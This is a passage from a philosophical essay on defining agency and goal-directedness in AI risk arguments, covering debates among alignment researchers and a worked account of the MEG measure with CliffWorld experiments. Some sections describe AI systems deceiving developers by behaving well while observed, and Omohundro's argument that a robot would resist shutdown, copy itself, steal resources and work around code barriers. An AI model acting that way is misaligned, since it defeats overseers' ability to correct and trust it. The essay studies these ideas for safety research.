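The second premise is more plausible for systems that are "goal-directed" in AI Impacts' sense, which consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, because power would help to bring about many such outcomes. But the first premise now claims much more, and the fact that a system maximises some utility function no longer establishes it. AI Impacts argues that pressure towards consistency tends to make systems goal-directed in this stronger sense. That further argument, if correct, would help to supply the missing step.

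Commercial uses of the word have the same gap. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for their users, so a program that books restaurant tables without supervision counts as one. It is easy to show that advanced AI systems will be agents in this sense, but that gives no reason to think they will seek power.

We can test a risk argument for equivocation by writing the same definition of "agent" into both premises and checking whether each is still plausible. Hempel's principles of confirmation fail a similar test, because no single sense of "confirms" makes them all true. The conclusion of a risk argument follows only if everything that counts as an agent in the first premise also counts as one in the second, so it isn't enough for both premises to be about agency in Belleri's loose sense.

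An argument about agents may fail even if it uses a single definition throughout. People who say that agents seek power usually mean that most of them do. Most birds can fly, but penguins are birds and can't. Anyone who argues that advanced AI systems will seek power because most agents do therefore has to give a reason to think that those systems will be typical agents, especially as their developers will be trying to make them safe.

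*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* separates the premise that advanced AI will be agentic by default from the premise that it will seek power by default. Each could be true or false, which gives four scenarios, and the essay recommends different strategies for them. It also considers Eric Drexler's proposal that superintelligence might consist of many narrow, task-specific systems, which could make the first premise false. Separating the premises makes equivocation easier to spot, although "agentic" still has to mean the same thing in both.

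Strawson's objection does apply to one way of using this test. A critic who defines an agent as anything like the restaurant program can easily make the second premise false. But that leaves open whether the systems people worry about would seek power, just as replacing "warm" with "temperature" left the puzzle about the plate unsolved. To refute the argument, the critic has to show that it also fails on definitions its defenders could reasonably adopt.

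### Shah on prediction and risk

Rohin Shah raised a related problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. If agency means being predictable by the intentional stance, Shah wrote, one has to think "well, I guess AI risk wasn't actually about agency". People who argue for AI risk expect a system to do something new, such as cause human extinction, because it is an agent. But past success in predicting the system can't show that the predictions would hold in a catastrophe, so the argument would have to rest on evidence about the system's mechanism or training.

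Shah accepted the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency, so the definition was similar to the old concept, but it left out what the risk argument needed. Strawson worried about scientific concepts that were too far from ordinary ones, but a definition that captures the ordinary concept well can also change the subject of an argument.

jbkjr, who wrote the post, replied that one can require the intentional stance to predict a system's behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. Expecting it to do so takes further assumptions about the system's design and training, but these assumptions explain why the predictions would hold and don't have to replace the intentional stance as the meaning of "agent". Shah agreed. This seems to be the best reply. If we accept it, the first premise of the risk argument would be the substantial empirical claim that goals will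 reliably predict what advanced AI systems do, even in situations unlike any that people have observed.

Another worry is that agency defined this way depends on the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Alex Flint, reviewing jbkjr's post, asked what anyone should do about AI risk if agency is in the eye of the beholder. But people who choose a model can't choose whether it fits. A risk argument could use the same model in both premises, claiming that the model will fit advanced AI systems in new situations and that systems it fits in this way will seek power. The truth of both claims would then not depend on the observer.

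Shah made a similar comment on a draft of a 2021 literature review about goal-directedness. The reviewers had proposed that the more goal-directed a system is, the better goal-based explanations should predict its behaviour compared with mechanical ones. Shah thought this was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but doubted that it could reveal much about AI risk, which was Shah's reason for wanting a definition. The reviewers answered that human intuitions are better calibrated for systems that people can explain by their goals, so scenarios involving such systems deserve more credence. This reply is weak because people's intuitions about goals come mostly from humans and animals and may not be calibrated for AI systems, and a danger that is easier to imagine is not therefore more likely.

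One of the reviewers gave a better answer in a later discussion, which was to formalise the cluster of ideas people have in mind when they talk about goal-directedness and then check whether the risk arguments work with the formal version. If the arguments failed, that would be strong evidence against them, because their defenders had relied on those ideas. A commenter preferred to search directly for a definition that makes the arguments work, and to reject the arguments if there is none. That search is harder to complete, but it covers a case the reviewer's plan could miss, where the arguments fail on everything people currently mean by "goal-directed" but work on a definition no one has yet proposed.

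## Deciding what a definition of agency is for

In 2021, Adam Shimi and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how to define "goal-directed" on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. Shimi, one of the reviewers, wanted to formalise what people mean by the term. Kokotajlo, a commenter, preferred to search directly for a definition that makes the risk arguments work. Shimi called these the forward and backward approaches.

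Researchers who take the forward approach write a definition based on their intuitions, check it against those intuitions, and only then check whether the risk arguments work with it. Those who take the backward approach start with a risk argument and work out what property a system must have for the argument to apply to it. Shimi planned to do both and expected them to converge, but gradually lost interest in the backward approach.

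The order of the checks matters because researchers who test a definition against their intuitions first may reject it before finding out how useful it is, as they would have rejected *piscis*.

### Five tests from the literature

Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman collected intuitions about goal-directedness from philosophy, neuroscience and alignment research, and turned them into five tests for a definition. They did not endorse every intuition, but they thought anyone proposing a definition should address them all.

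Their test rules out any definition of a goal that includes every utility function, since everything maximises some utility function. One fix is to count only functions whose expected value the system can change through its actions. A rock then has no goals, because nothing it can do changes the expected value of any function. Another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo, proposed dropping utility functions and describing a system's goals in terms of its own concepts. Such goals might refer to the system's thoughts or to rules of conduct as well as to outcomes, but researchers would need a way to find out what the system's concepts are.

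The explainability test, which Shah had doubts about, compares goals with mechanical explanations as ways of predicting a system's behavior. The reviewers used the physicist Max Tegmark's example of a footballer scoring the winning goal. Newton's laws and the force of the kick explain the ball's path most simply, but the best explanation of the player's actions is the wish to score.

Goal-directedness should also increase with generalization, which is a system's ability to adapt when its circumstances change. Psychologists and neuroscientists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit for more than fifty years. Habits are quick and take little effort but are inflexible, whereas goal-directed behaviour requires deliberation and adjusts to new conditions. The reviewers found nobody who denied the connection between goal-directedness and generalization, at least for reasonably competent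 systems.

The test of far-sightedness requires more goal-directed systems to consider consequences over longer periods.

On competence, the reviewers distinguished how fully a system can achieve its goal from how efficiently it pursues it. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one, so a definition should require only enough ability for the goal to show. Efficiency, however, should increase with goal-directedness. The reviewers mentioned a possible objection based on Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer", a system that picks at random from, say, the top 5 per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. Taylor hoped that a quantilizer could run a successful paper clip factory without trying to turn the universe into paper clips. If so, it would still achieve its goal, but less efficiently. Perhaps, then, alignment researchers associate efficiency with goal-directedness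 because very efficient systems are dangerous, and not because efficiency is part of having a goal.

The reviewers justified using intuitions as tests by citing Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment and compares the role of intuitions in philosophy to that of experimental data in science. On this view, a definition should mostly agree with intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and someone who rejects one intuition needs solid support from most of the others.

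Far-sightedness is a problem for this comparison. Neuroscientists and Dennett allow a system to be goal-directed even if it considers only immediate consequences, as a person might when swatting a fly. The requirement to look far ahead comes almost entirely from alignment research. The reviewers suggested that it came from safety concerns, such as a system gathering resources for later use or behaving well until its developers stop watching. Alignment researchers had already adapted the concept to a purpose before anyone collected their intuitions about it.

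Experimental data can test a theory because they don't simply repeat what the theory predicts. An intuition that people acquired from risk arguments can't independently support those arguments in the same way. A definition can still reasonably include far-sightedness, but the reason to include it is that certain arguments depend on it. Anyone who includes it must then show that advanced AI systems will be far-sighted.

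The reviewers didn't treat far-sightedness as essential when they compared existing proposals. They thought two were especially promising, a version of Dennett's intentional stance formalized with utility functions and a definition by Kosoy. Roughly, Kosoy counts a policy as highly goal-directed if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well takes much longer to describe than the goal itself. Kosoy's definition doesn't mention long-term consequences, and Dennett gives them no special importance.

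### Omohundro's chess robot

Shimi's main argument against the backward approach was that it leads back to the intuitions. Shimi's example was Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will develop certain drives. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by choosing whatever actions will probably achieve it. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

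One of these drives is self-improvement. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or learns to learn faster, it will play better in every later game, so a single change to its software can help it more than any move on the board. Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent such changes. If they put barriers around the robot's code, it would look for ways around them. If they gave it an aversion to modifying itself, it might build another program to do the work instead.

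Omohundro also argued that such systems will try to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving from one to the next, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such preferences before it wastes resources acting on them.

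Shimi found that every argument relied on the idea that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goal. This seemed to be just the property that the forward approach was meant to formalise. Shimi concluded that researchers should work on the intuitions, because the arguments depended on them completely.

But this analysis stops too early. Suppose that the chess robot has to stop playing for a day to upgrade itself, which costs it 20 wins, and that it then wins one more game every day than it would have done. Over the next week it gains only 7 wins, so a robot that cares about this week's total should not upgrade. Over the next year it gains 365, so a robot that cares about the yearly total should. In general, an upgrade that costs *c* wins and adds *b* wins a day is worth making for a robot that looks *T* days ahead only if

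$$bT > c.$$

The argument for self-improvement that takes resources therefore depends on how far ahead a system looks, and "tries to get better at achieving its goal" doesn't specify how far. The argument also depends on which actions the system considers. A program that chooses only among legal chess moves will never choose to rewrite its own code, however far ahead it looks. Omohundro himself also required that the system have some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

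It also matters what the goal is about. Omohundro imagined a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register and has the goal of making that number as large as possible. It could increase the number directly and never play chess, so it would have no reason to become a better player, whereas a robot whose goal is to win actual games would.

Working backwards from Omohundro's argument gives a more specific result than Shimi expected. The argument applies to systems that look far ahead, can consider changing themselves, can foresee the effects, and have goals that such changes would serve. A researcher can examine each of these properties separately. Shah's risk argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* explicitly includes the first, since it starts from the premise that very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals.

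### Kokotajlo and Ngo's replies

Kokotajlo proposed what he called the obvious definition. A typical goal-directed system contains an explicit representation of some way the world could be, considers a range of plans for bringing it about, and acts on the plan that seems most effective. Anything relevantly similar to such a system is also goal-directed. Kokotajlo liked this definition partly because "relevantly similar" makes people ask why they want to know whether a system is goal-directed. Shimi thought it sounded like the intentional stance. Kokotajlo answered that Dennett had already decided that the relevant similarities were those that help predict behaviour, and so had excluded people who care about a system's internal workings.

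When Shimi argued against the backward approach, Kokotajlo replied that intuitions should guide the search for a definition but shouldn't be a test it has to pass. Otherwise researchers might reject a definition that would have worked in the risk arguments. For example, an intuition that goals must belong to a single unified mind might lead researchers to look first at individual programs. If they used it as a test, they would have to reject any definition that attributed a goal to a group of programs, even if the group was dangerous in the way the argument described.

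Shimi agreed that a definition could violate some intuitions if it worked for the risk arguments. By then the disagreement was mostly about how to spend research time. Kokotajlo's distinction still matters because a researcher who uses intuitions only as a guide can reject an intuition without first explaining why it was wrong.

Ngo questioned whether the two approaches were distinct. Someone taking the forward approach has to decide which intuitions to formalise. They will probably miss important ideas if they use only intuitions about human goals, but if they use intuitions about extreme cases such as superintelligent machines, they are already close to the backward approach.

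Ngo also thought that Shimi was wrong to expect either approach to find one fundamental property. In Ngo's view, agency has no formal definition, just as tables and democracy have none. It is better to treat such a concept as a loose cluster of traits, decide which ones are worth including, study how they affect one another, and then break down each trait in the same way. Ngo noted that academic philosophers were moving in this direction under the name "conceptual engineering", and described a version of the backward approach with four steps:

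1. People could build AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. These systems would have certain kinds of thinking in common, such as making long-term plans and pursuing subgoals that help with almost any final goal.
3. By studying what kinds of thinking would make such systems dangerous, researchers can identify traits that contribute a lot to the danger but little to the systems' abilities.
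4. They can then try to design training that prevents some of those traits from arising.

Intuition helps at the start, when researchers pick out the systems to worry about. After that, they choose traits by what they contribute, so they could find that a trait central to the everyday idea of agency is harmless, or that another is dangerous but hard to do without. Long-term planning may be both dangerous and hard to do without, since an assistant that can't plan ahead won't be much use on a project that lasts for months.

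This differs from the explications of fish and temperature because Ngo doesn't aim to replace "agency" with a single exact concept. The result might be several concepts, each more exact than "agency" and each covering one useful trait. That is still consistent with Carnap's method, which allowed "confirms" to be replaced by two concepts because the word had two meanings.

Shimi admitted that the distinction between the approaches had "felt shakier by the day" and that Ngo's point had persuaded Shimi to abandon it. But Shimi still believed there was a core concept of goal-directedness, close to the human case, which researchers could find and then adapt to different uses. They could start with the version for alignment, but Shimi expected finding the core first to be more efficient.

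### Halpern's way of fitting a definition to a problem

To explain this position, Shimi quoted an interview with Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who works on causation. Livengood described how definitions develop when critics test them only with counterexamples. In Plato's early dialogues, someone offers a definition of courage or piety, Socrates finds a counterexample, the other person repairs the definition, and they repeat this until everyone gets tired and leaves. Much of the recent literature on causation looks similar. In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis proposed, roughly, that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Critics found problems, Lewis published repairs in 1986 and 2000, and another appeared after his death.

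Livengood contrasted this with the work of Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell who has written books on knowledge and causation. Halpern also goes through the philosophers' puzzles and formalizes the central idea, but he then considers the kind of problem he wants the definition to solve. That may impose further constraints, and he may have to change the definition until it looks odd in ordinary language but works very well for the problem. Livengood thought that philosophers should do this more often, because a specific problem determines what counts as a right or wrong answer.

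Shimi took this as support for finding the core concept before adapting it. Halpern does start with puzzle cases, which shows that they can be a good source of ideas. But when ordinary language and the problem conflict, Halpern follows the problem, as Kokotajlo wanted. Halpern's practice also doesn't require a single core that suits every domain, since someone could take different ideas from the same puzzles for different problems.

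In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi withdrew an earlier argument against the backward approach, which starts from the applications of goal-directedness. Shimi had also claimed that deconfusion should always start from applications, and now saw that the two positions were incompatible. The rest of the post looked at how particular applications constrain the concept.

### What different uses require

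People who agree to start from an application may still have different applications in mind. In an exchange with Shimi, one commenter argued that the main reason to study goal-directedness is that humans may be goal-directed. Alignment is about building AI that does what humans want, so researchers need an account of what it is for humans to want things. Shimi was more interested in whether AI systems have to be goal-directed and whether they would be safer if they were less so. The commenter suggested that if Shimi's concept wasn't meant to cover many of the things people call goal-directedness, it should have a different name.

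A definition used to assess a risk argument has to apply to systems that nobody has built yet. It must include the features the argument depends on, such as a long planning horizon in an argument about resource-intensive self-improvement, but it doesn't have to say how to measure them. It should also let people predict from how a system is trained whether the system will meet it, as Ngo emphasised in another exchange with Shimi. A system that is trying to deceive its developers may behave well whenever they observe it, so a definition based on observed behaviour could miss the danger. If developers do produce a dangerously goal-directed system, they need to know how training caused it so that they can avoid producing another. Shimi thought that researchers should first find a definition they can check and then study how training produces the property. Ngo replied that they have to do both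 together, revising the definition as they examine examples, preferably of systems that someone could build.

To detect goals in a trained model, an investigator needs a definition that can be computed from the available evidence. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera) points out that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings. Kosoy's is an extreme case, because it uses the length of the shortest program that produces a policy, which no algorithm can compute in general. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides algorithms for a measure that can be used with a known utility function or a set of candidate utility functions.

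Investigators also need to know what kind of thing they are looking for. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tests of behaviour and probes of a model's internal states both assume that researchers can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to test. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model might pursue goals. In the clean case, the goal is fairly separate from the machinery that pursues it, so an investigator might hope to locate and identify it. In the messy case, goals and abilities are tangled together, and a search for one distinct goal could fail even if the model reliably pursues some outcome. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

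Far-sightedness plays a different role in detecting deceptive systems than in a risk argument. *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, 2020) discusses the idea that developers could look for deceptive systems by checking whether a system plans only for the short term, since deception probably requires longer plans. That check requires measuring the planning horizon separately. If developers combined it with other properties in one goal-directedness score, a system that pursued short-term goals very efficiently might score the same as a less efficient one with long-term plans, though only the one with long-term plans would be likely to deceive.

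Officials and companies applying a rule for deployed agents have to reach the same answer about the same product, preferably before anything goes wrong. Suppose a regulator wants AI agents to get a person's approval for every payment above a certain amount. The rule could define an agent as any program that can make such payments without a person approving each one. Companies could check this by looking at the program's permissions, without knowing whether it has a goal or how far ahead it plans. If the regulator used a measure of goal-directedness instead, a company could dispute which candidate goals to test, and a simple script that emptied customers' accounts might not count as an agent.

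These differences change how much Shah's tic-tac-toe table matters. Someone making a risk argument about behaviour in new situations should exclude the table, because it can't adapt when the rules change. An investigator looking for goals needs a test, such as reversing the rules, that distinguishes the table from the program that computes its moves. But if both could place bets with a customer's money, the regulator's rule should cover both.

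## A worked replacement: measuring goal-directedness by prediction

An investigator who wants to detect goals in an existing system needs a definition that yields a number. MacDermott and colleagues provide one, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores a policy by how much better an observer can predict it by assuming that it optimises a particular utility function. Their construction can be described in Carnap's two steps, first clarifying the old concept and then stating exact rules for the new one.

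### What "helps to predict" means

The explicandum is Dennett's idea that a system has goals if treating it as having them helps predict what it does. This idea could mean several things, and Dennett's examples rule some of them out.

One could describe the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because the observer already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing a goal therefore has to improve the prediction, not just produce an accurate one.

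The improvement in prediction can be partial. In a typical chess position a player has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Assuming that the player wants to win rarely lets us predict the exact move, but it rules out most of the others. The player doesn't have to be perfectly rational either, since Dennett starts by assuming ideal rationality and then revises downward.

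It is less clear what the prediction should improve on. Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's example of Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street by tracking its particles, and so would gain no accuracy by attributing goals to stockbrokers. If attributing goals had to predict better than the best other method available, stockbrokers would have goals relative to us but not relative to the Martians. Dennett rejects this conclusion because he thinks the pattern in the stockbrokers' behaviour is real whether or not an observer needs it to make predictions. MEG compares the prediction with random guessing, which is the same standard for everyone, so a thermostat can score well even though an engineer could predict it equally well from its wiring. Someone who thinks that goal-based explanations must outperform mechanical ones, as in the explainability test that Shimi and the other reviewers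 collected, would want a different measure.

MEG is also based only on behaviour, just as Dennett's definition in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies to a system "whatever its innards".

### Causal influence diagrams

For the second step, MacDermott and colleagues state their rules in terms of causal models, because pursuing a goal usually involves having a particular effect on the world.

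The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. A causal Bayesian network represents this with three variables: S for the side the cheese is on, D for the mouse's move, and T for whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from each cause to its direct effects, here from S to D and from both S and D to T. The network specifies the probability of each value of a variable given the values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it. It also lets an observer calculate what would happen if someone intervened, for example by carrying the mouse to the left.

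A causal influence diagram also sorts the variables into types. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three, which are decisions, utilities and everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what information is available when the system makes it. The diagram doesn't fix the probabilities of the decision's possible values, because a policy supplies them. To turn the mouse's network into an influence diagram, we treat D as a decision and add a utility U that depends on T.

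According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a causal graph can represent Dennett's physical stance, and an influence diagram can represent his intentional stance. Redrawing the mouse's network as an influence diagram therefore expresses the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing a goal, without changing the causal facts. MEG measures how much that hypothesis helps predict the mouse's behavior.

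### Building the definition

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, since a system can pursue a goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore start with every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse can attain any average between −1 and +1. Including all these levels avoids assuming that only a perfect optimiser has goals.

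Many policies may attain the same level. For example, a mouse can get the cheese 80 per cent of the time by going to it with probability 0.8 on either side. It can also do so by always getting cheese on the left and getting cheese on the right 60 per cent of the time. The second policy includes a preference for the left that wanting cheese doesn't explain. To avoid such extra assumptions, MEG uses the most random policy at each level. The measure of randomness is entropy:

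$$H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \log \pi(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)\right]$$

Here π(D | Pa_D) is the probability that the policy π gives to the action taken at decision D, given the values of D's parents (the information available at that point). The sum covers all the system's decisions, and 𝔼_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and zero when the available information always determines the action. The evenly reliable mouse has an entropy of 0.50, and the one that prefers the left has 0.34, so the first provides the prediction.

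The last step is to see how well these policies predict the system's actual behaviour, compared with chance:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, π is the policy we are scoring and U is the utility function we suppose it optimises. Π_U contains the most random policies at each attainable level of U, and π′ is one of them. The first logarithm is large when π′ gave a high probability to what the system did. The number of actions available at D is |dom(D)|, so the second logarithm is what an observer would score by treating every action as equally likely. The maximum selects the level of competence that gives the best predictions.

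Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, and assuming that the player wants to win narrows these to 6 equally likely ones. If the player chooses one of the 6, the gain at that move is log(1/6) − log(1/30), or about 1.6. If there is only one possible action, as with the lectern, the gain is zero.

### The mouse's score

Consider a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. When there is one decision, the most random policy at each level chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero it makes every action equally likely, and as it grows the policy concentrates on the best action. To match the mouse, β must satisfy

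$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}} = 0.8.$$

The two actions have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so one is four times as likely as the other. Their utilities differ by 2, so the ratio of their probabilities is e^{2β}. Therefore e^{2β} = 4, and β = log 2, or about 0.69. If the utilities had been 1 and 0, β would have been log 4, but the policy would have been the same.

The best prediction gives the mouse's actual move a probability of 0.8 when it goes to the cheese and 0.2 when it doesn't. Its average logarithm is

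$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

A random guess gives each move a probability of 1/2, so the average log probability is log(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The same calculation gives the other scores below.

| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
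| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. Ten independent trials with the mouse that scores 0.19 typically multiply the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy by about 7. With the perfect mouse, each trial doubles the odds, so ten trials multiply them by 1,024.

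The score counts only predictability that the proposed goal explains. A mouse that always turns right is completely predictable, but it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse does, so its score with respect to cheese is zero.

The mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The best prediction now has β = −log 2, which reverses the two probabilities and leaves the accuracy unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by describing MEG as a measure of how unlikely it is that the policy's performance on U is an accident. Consistently missing the cheese is as hard to explain by chance as consistently finding it. But someone who asks whether the mouse wants cheese probably doesn't want the same answer for both mice. The paper's simple fix is to make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random.

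Changing the sign still wouldn't show why the mouse misses the cheese. It might dislike cheese, or it might want cheese but reliably mistake left for right. An observer using Dennett's strategy could attribute a false belief to the mouse in the second case, but MEG calculates expected utility from the true causal model, so the mouse gets the same score in both cases.

### Three required properties

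MacDermott and colleagues set out three properties that a measure of goal-directedness should have and proved that MEG has them. In Carnap's terms, one property mainly contributes to exactness and the other two to similarity.

The score doesn't change if we multiply the utility function by any number other than zero or add a constant to it. This makes MEG more exact by connecting it with utility theory, in which the size of the units and the position of zero are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. With maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for inferring a system's goals from its behaviour, the result can depend on the scale of the utilities. If we insert the mouse's utilities into its formula, the average log probability of the perfect mouse's moves is −0.13. If we first double the utilities, it rises to −0.018, so the mouse appears more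 goal-directed although neither its behaviour nor its supposed preferences have changed. MEG avoids this because β halves when the utilities double.

The proof establishes a broader invariance than utility theory requires. As Levine notes, multiplying a utility function by a constant preserves the preferences it represents only if the constant is positive. Multiplying by −1 turns a preference for cheese into a preference for avoiding it, yet MEG stays the same. The signed version of the score stays the same only under multiplication by a positive constant.

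MEG also has fixed bounds:

$$0 \leq \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) \leq \sum_D \log |\mathrm{dom}(D)|$$

A completely random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum. This preserves part of the old concept, since a random walk through a maze gives no sign of a goal, but heading straight for the cheese does. The random policy is always in Π_U, because no policy is more random at the level of utility it attains. The best prediction therefore does at least as well as chance, so the score is never negative.

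If several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal. If the utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal and scores zero. The upper bound also grows with the number of choices. A perfect mouse scores 0.69 for its one decision, while a chess program that always finds the only best move among 30 scores 3.4 per move. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it means we can't use raw scores to compare the agency of a mouse and a chess program.

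The third property is that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. All policies then attain the same expected utility, so the most random one is the uniform policy, which predicts no better than chance. This again preserves similarity, because it seems wrong to attribute a goal to something that can make no difference to it. Shimi and the other reviewers considered restricting goals to utility functions whose expected value a system can change. In MEG this restriction follows from the definition. However, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* later raised problem cases in which the grid has no cheese, or has a black hole in place of the cheese.

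### When a means looks like an end

An investigator often doesn't know which utility function to test. For example, they may suspect that a post recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to these cases by letting the investigator choose a set of target variables and taking the highest score for any utility function defined on them. For the mouse, with T as the target, the only possibilities that matter are preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent, and the first two give the same score.

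This extension makes it possible to prove a theorem about means and ends. We ordinarily say that someone who wants an end also wants the means to it. Earlier work by Everitt, Carey and colleagues made part of this exact by using causal influence diagrams to show that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Their example is a recommender that tries to maximise clicks. The posts it shows affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so the recommender may benefit from changing those opinions.

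But the recommender might want different opinions in different circumstances. If so, no single preference about opinions would predict its choices well, and it wouldn't appear to have opinions as a goal. The theorem gives a condition under which this cannot happen. Let D be the decisions, T the variables at the end of the process and S some other set of variables. Then

$$\text{if } D \perp T \mid S, \quad \mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \leq \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

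The condition D ⊥ T | S means that S blocks every path between D and T in the diagram. Once we know S, learning what the system decided gives no further information about T. Users' opinions don't satisfy this condition for the recommender, because the posts also affect clicks directly.

Suppose instead that getting cheese affects whether a mouse survives the winter, and that its move has no other effect on survival. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with the cheese and a 30 per cent chance without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, we can assign a utility of 0.9 to getting the cheese and 0.3 to missing it. Every policy then has the same expected utility on both scales. The proof does this in general by giving each state s of S the utility

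$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(T=t \mid S=s)\,U_T(t),$$

which is the average utility of the later outcomes t that may follow from it. The probabilities in this sum don't depend on the policy, because S blocks every path. So any prediction we can derive from a goal about T can also be derived from a goal about S. The best prediction for S must be at least as good, and there may be better ones.

MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because this evidence can't distinguish them from goals the system pursues for their own sake. The ordinary concept of a goal suggests a connection between means and ends, but we couldn't derive this inequality from it, since it has neither a numerical scale nor an exact account of when one variable blocks another. The theorem is therefore an example of fruitfulness in Carnap's sense.

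If tomorrow's state blocks every path from today's decisions to next week's outcomes, a system that is goal-directed towards next week must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow. An investigator can therefore look for evidence of distant goals without waiting for the distant outcomes, and a low score for tomorrow would rule out a high score for next week. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't establish a long-term goal, because a system that cares only about tomorrow could also get one. An investigator worried about deception would still need another way to distinguish the two kinds of system.

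### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues provide algorithms for systems that make a series of decisions in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. When the utility function is known, exactly one most random policy achieves each attainable level of expected utility, and a single value of β determines that policy. The algorithm then compares the system's expected utility with that of the predicting policy, raising β if the system's is higher and lowering β if it is lower, until the two match. For the mouse that scores 0.19, the algorithm could start at β = 0, where the predicted expected utility is 0, and increase β to log 2, where it is 0.6.

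They tested this in CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. It receives +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. The researchers measured MEG for this reward function. They also searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, using a small neural network to represent the candidate functions.

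The first experiment made good policies worse by replacing a fraction of their actions with random ones. With 10 per cent random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 50 per cent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both were below 0.1. The scores fell as expected, but the gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large for a policy that usually chooses the best action. A probable explanation is that MEG models a moderately competent system as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. These policies made random moves as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, so the known reward predicted their actions poorly. If so, the score depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number.

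The second experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG, known reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the known reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. This explanation fits the overall pattern, although the score rises slightly between three and four squares. The other score stays high because the optimal policy consistently heads for the nearest part of the goal region, and a utility function that rewards only that part predicts the policy better than the actual reward does.

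The best-scoring utility function was narrower than the one the researchers had used to choose the policy, which is a warning for anyone trying to discover a system's goals. A system that valued all four squares equally might go to a distant one if the near ones disappeared, while a system with the narrower goal would have no reason to.

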